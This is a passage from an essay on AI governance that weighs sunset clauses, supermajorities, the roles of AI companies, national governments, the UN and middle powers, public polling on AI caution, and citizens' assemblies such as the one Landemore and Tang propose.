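A legislature can choose between a law that lasts until repeal and one that expires unless renewed by asking which mistake would be easier to correct. A ban on settlement probes should last until repeal, because a single launch after an accidental lapse might do permanent damage, while keeping the ban too long would lose people some time. It is safer to let an agency's power to hold back a company's new model expire unless legislators renew it, because officials could abuse that power for years.

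A scheduled review forces people to discuss a rule but leaves it in force if they can't agree. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it, and in 2017 a large majority said no. That vote is better evidence that people accept the constitution than the lack of objection Madison counted as assent. But people who control the agenda can turn a review into a formality.

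Requiring a supermajority for repeal protects a rule from brief shifts in public opinion, but it also gives a minority a veto. Any 13 American states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and the 13 least populous together have less than 5% of the population. Such a barrier makes sense for a few prohibitions on irreversible acts, but it would be dangerous for detailed technical rules, which may be out of date within a year.

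### Companies and governments

Somebody alive now has to choose these terms. AI companies now make many of the decisions because they own the systems and understand them best. They can also act quickly, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. But nobody elected them, and they profit from the technology whose risks they judge. OpenAI itself accepts that society must eventually set the limit on how capable AI becomes.

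Görgen describes Altman's plan for an international forum, led by Washington, that would set global standards and give access to the technology only to those who followed them. A country that depended on American AI could hardly refuse, so its agreement would mean little.

National governments have a stronger claim, since they can enforce laws and, in democracies, voters can remove them. But voters in Kenya can't remove an American president. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), a statement by the citizens' movement Eumans published in Eunews, objects to "a handful of companies and two governments" setting almost all the terms of AI development. It notes that Amodei would have democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Under that plan, the size of the lead would determine how much caution everyone else got.

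### Countries outside the race

Most countries have no company developing frontier AI. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* argues that African countries mostly use models built elsewhere, yet may suffer more than their share of fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It calls for a formal voice for these countries in setting the rules, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and money to train regulators. Görgen adds that job losses will be worst in economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform.

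Richer countries without frontier laboratories face a related difficulty. According to a memo published by Uppsala University (2026), they can adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or hold back and risk falling irreversibly behind. The memo recommends that they pool their computing power, energy, data and talent to build their own models. This would give them more influence but would also add another competitor to a race that many people already consider too fast.

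PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil admit AI products to their combined markets only if the makers accept safety tests and independent audits. A company could ignore one small country, but probably not all of these together. The threat of losing these markets would be weaker if a company earned most of its income from AI systems working inside its own laboratories.

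The United Nations is the obvious place for these countries to be heard, since nearly every state has a seat. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call for control of frontier models. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability levels. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those of Australia, Germany, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

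António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Without the United States and China, the institution could inspect few of the data centres that matter, even if it represented much of the world.

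The UN is also slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on developing AI. He would rather governments enforced existing laws against hacking and held developers liable.

Giving every government a seat also doesn't ensure that every person is represented. The Security Council discussed AI in September with several company heads and Bengio. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that, apart from member countries' representatives, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke.

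### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that many people want more caution than they are getting. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that a combined 64% thought such AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

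Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,000 American adults a different question earlier that year. They could choose between the government keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of the respondents, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not cover how much of a slowdown people would accept, or what they would want if China did not slow down.

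These surveys are a year old, and the field has changed quickly. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged in recent months, but that polls give only a broad indication of how people judge particular proposals. The surveys also cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly gives people time to study a question before they answer it. Organisers select members at random, as courts do with juries, and the members hear experts and debate recommendations. Brussels regularly brings 45 citizens together with 15 members of its regional parliament, according to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026). Elected politicians usually decide whether to adopt an assembly's proposals.

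In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare pacing frontier AI to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he has stopped trusting the others.

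Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing ahead is worth 4, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. With one rival, a company should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. With five rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 83% sure of each one.

Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and countries need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Citizens with no stake in any company might be more credible, though they would still have to rely on experts to tell them what the inspectors found.

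The argument fails if a leader values being ahead more than a safe shared slowdown. Such a leader will race even if he trusts everyone else completely, and no witness can change that. A worldwide assembly would also have an unfamiliar balance of power. If its 1,000 members were allocated by population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The US government might accept such an assembly as a witness, but probably not as a legislature.

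Because assemblies also take time, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed in August to start with a consultation run by AI systems, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then correct the draft in online debates, and national assemblies, referendums and a final global assembly would follow if there was time. AI companies have already tried parts of this. Meta gathered the views of nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries on harassment in virtual reality, and Anthropic trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans.

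Landemore admits that the quick version would have limited legitimacy. It would reach only people who use the companies' products, and the companies' own models would summarise the answers. She cites The Economist, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Her finished document would have no legal force. She hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, but a singularity may not leave that much time.

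Other critics object to choosing rulers by lot at all. Landemore would eventually replace elected politicians with rotating groups of citizens, and The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that her system would be undemocratic. People who lose an election can at least campaign in the next one, whereas most people would never sit in an assembly. The objection is weaker against an assembly that only advises or observes.

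An assembly could also have a narrower task. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards review whether the officials acted legitimately. For example, they could decide how long an agency may hold back a new model without giving public reasons. Officials could still respond within hours.

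People who aren't born yet can't sit in an assembly, however its members are chosen. As a substitute, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents in 2015 to discuss its plans as if they were living there in 2060. They were more willing than other residents to accept burdens in the present for the sake of the future. An assembly on AI could give some members the same task, and they might notice burdens that the other members were passing on to later generations. They would still have to guess what later people will value, and they could be wrong, as a European in 1600 would have been about us.
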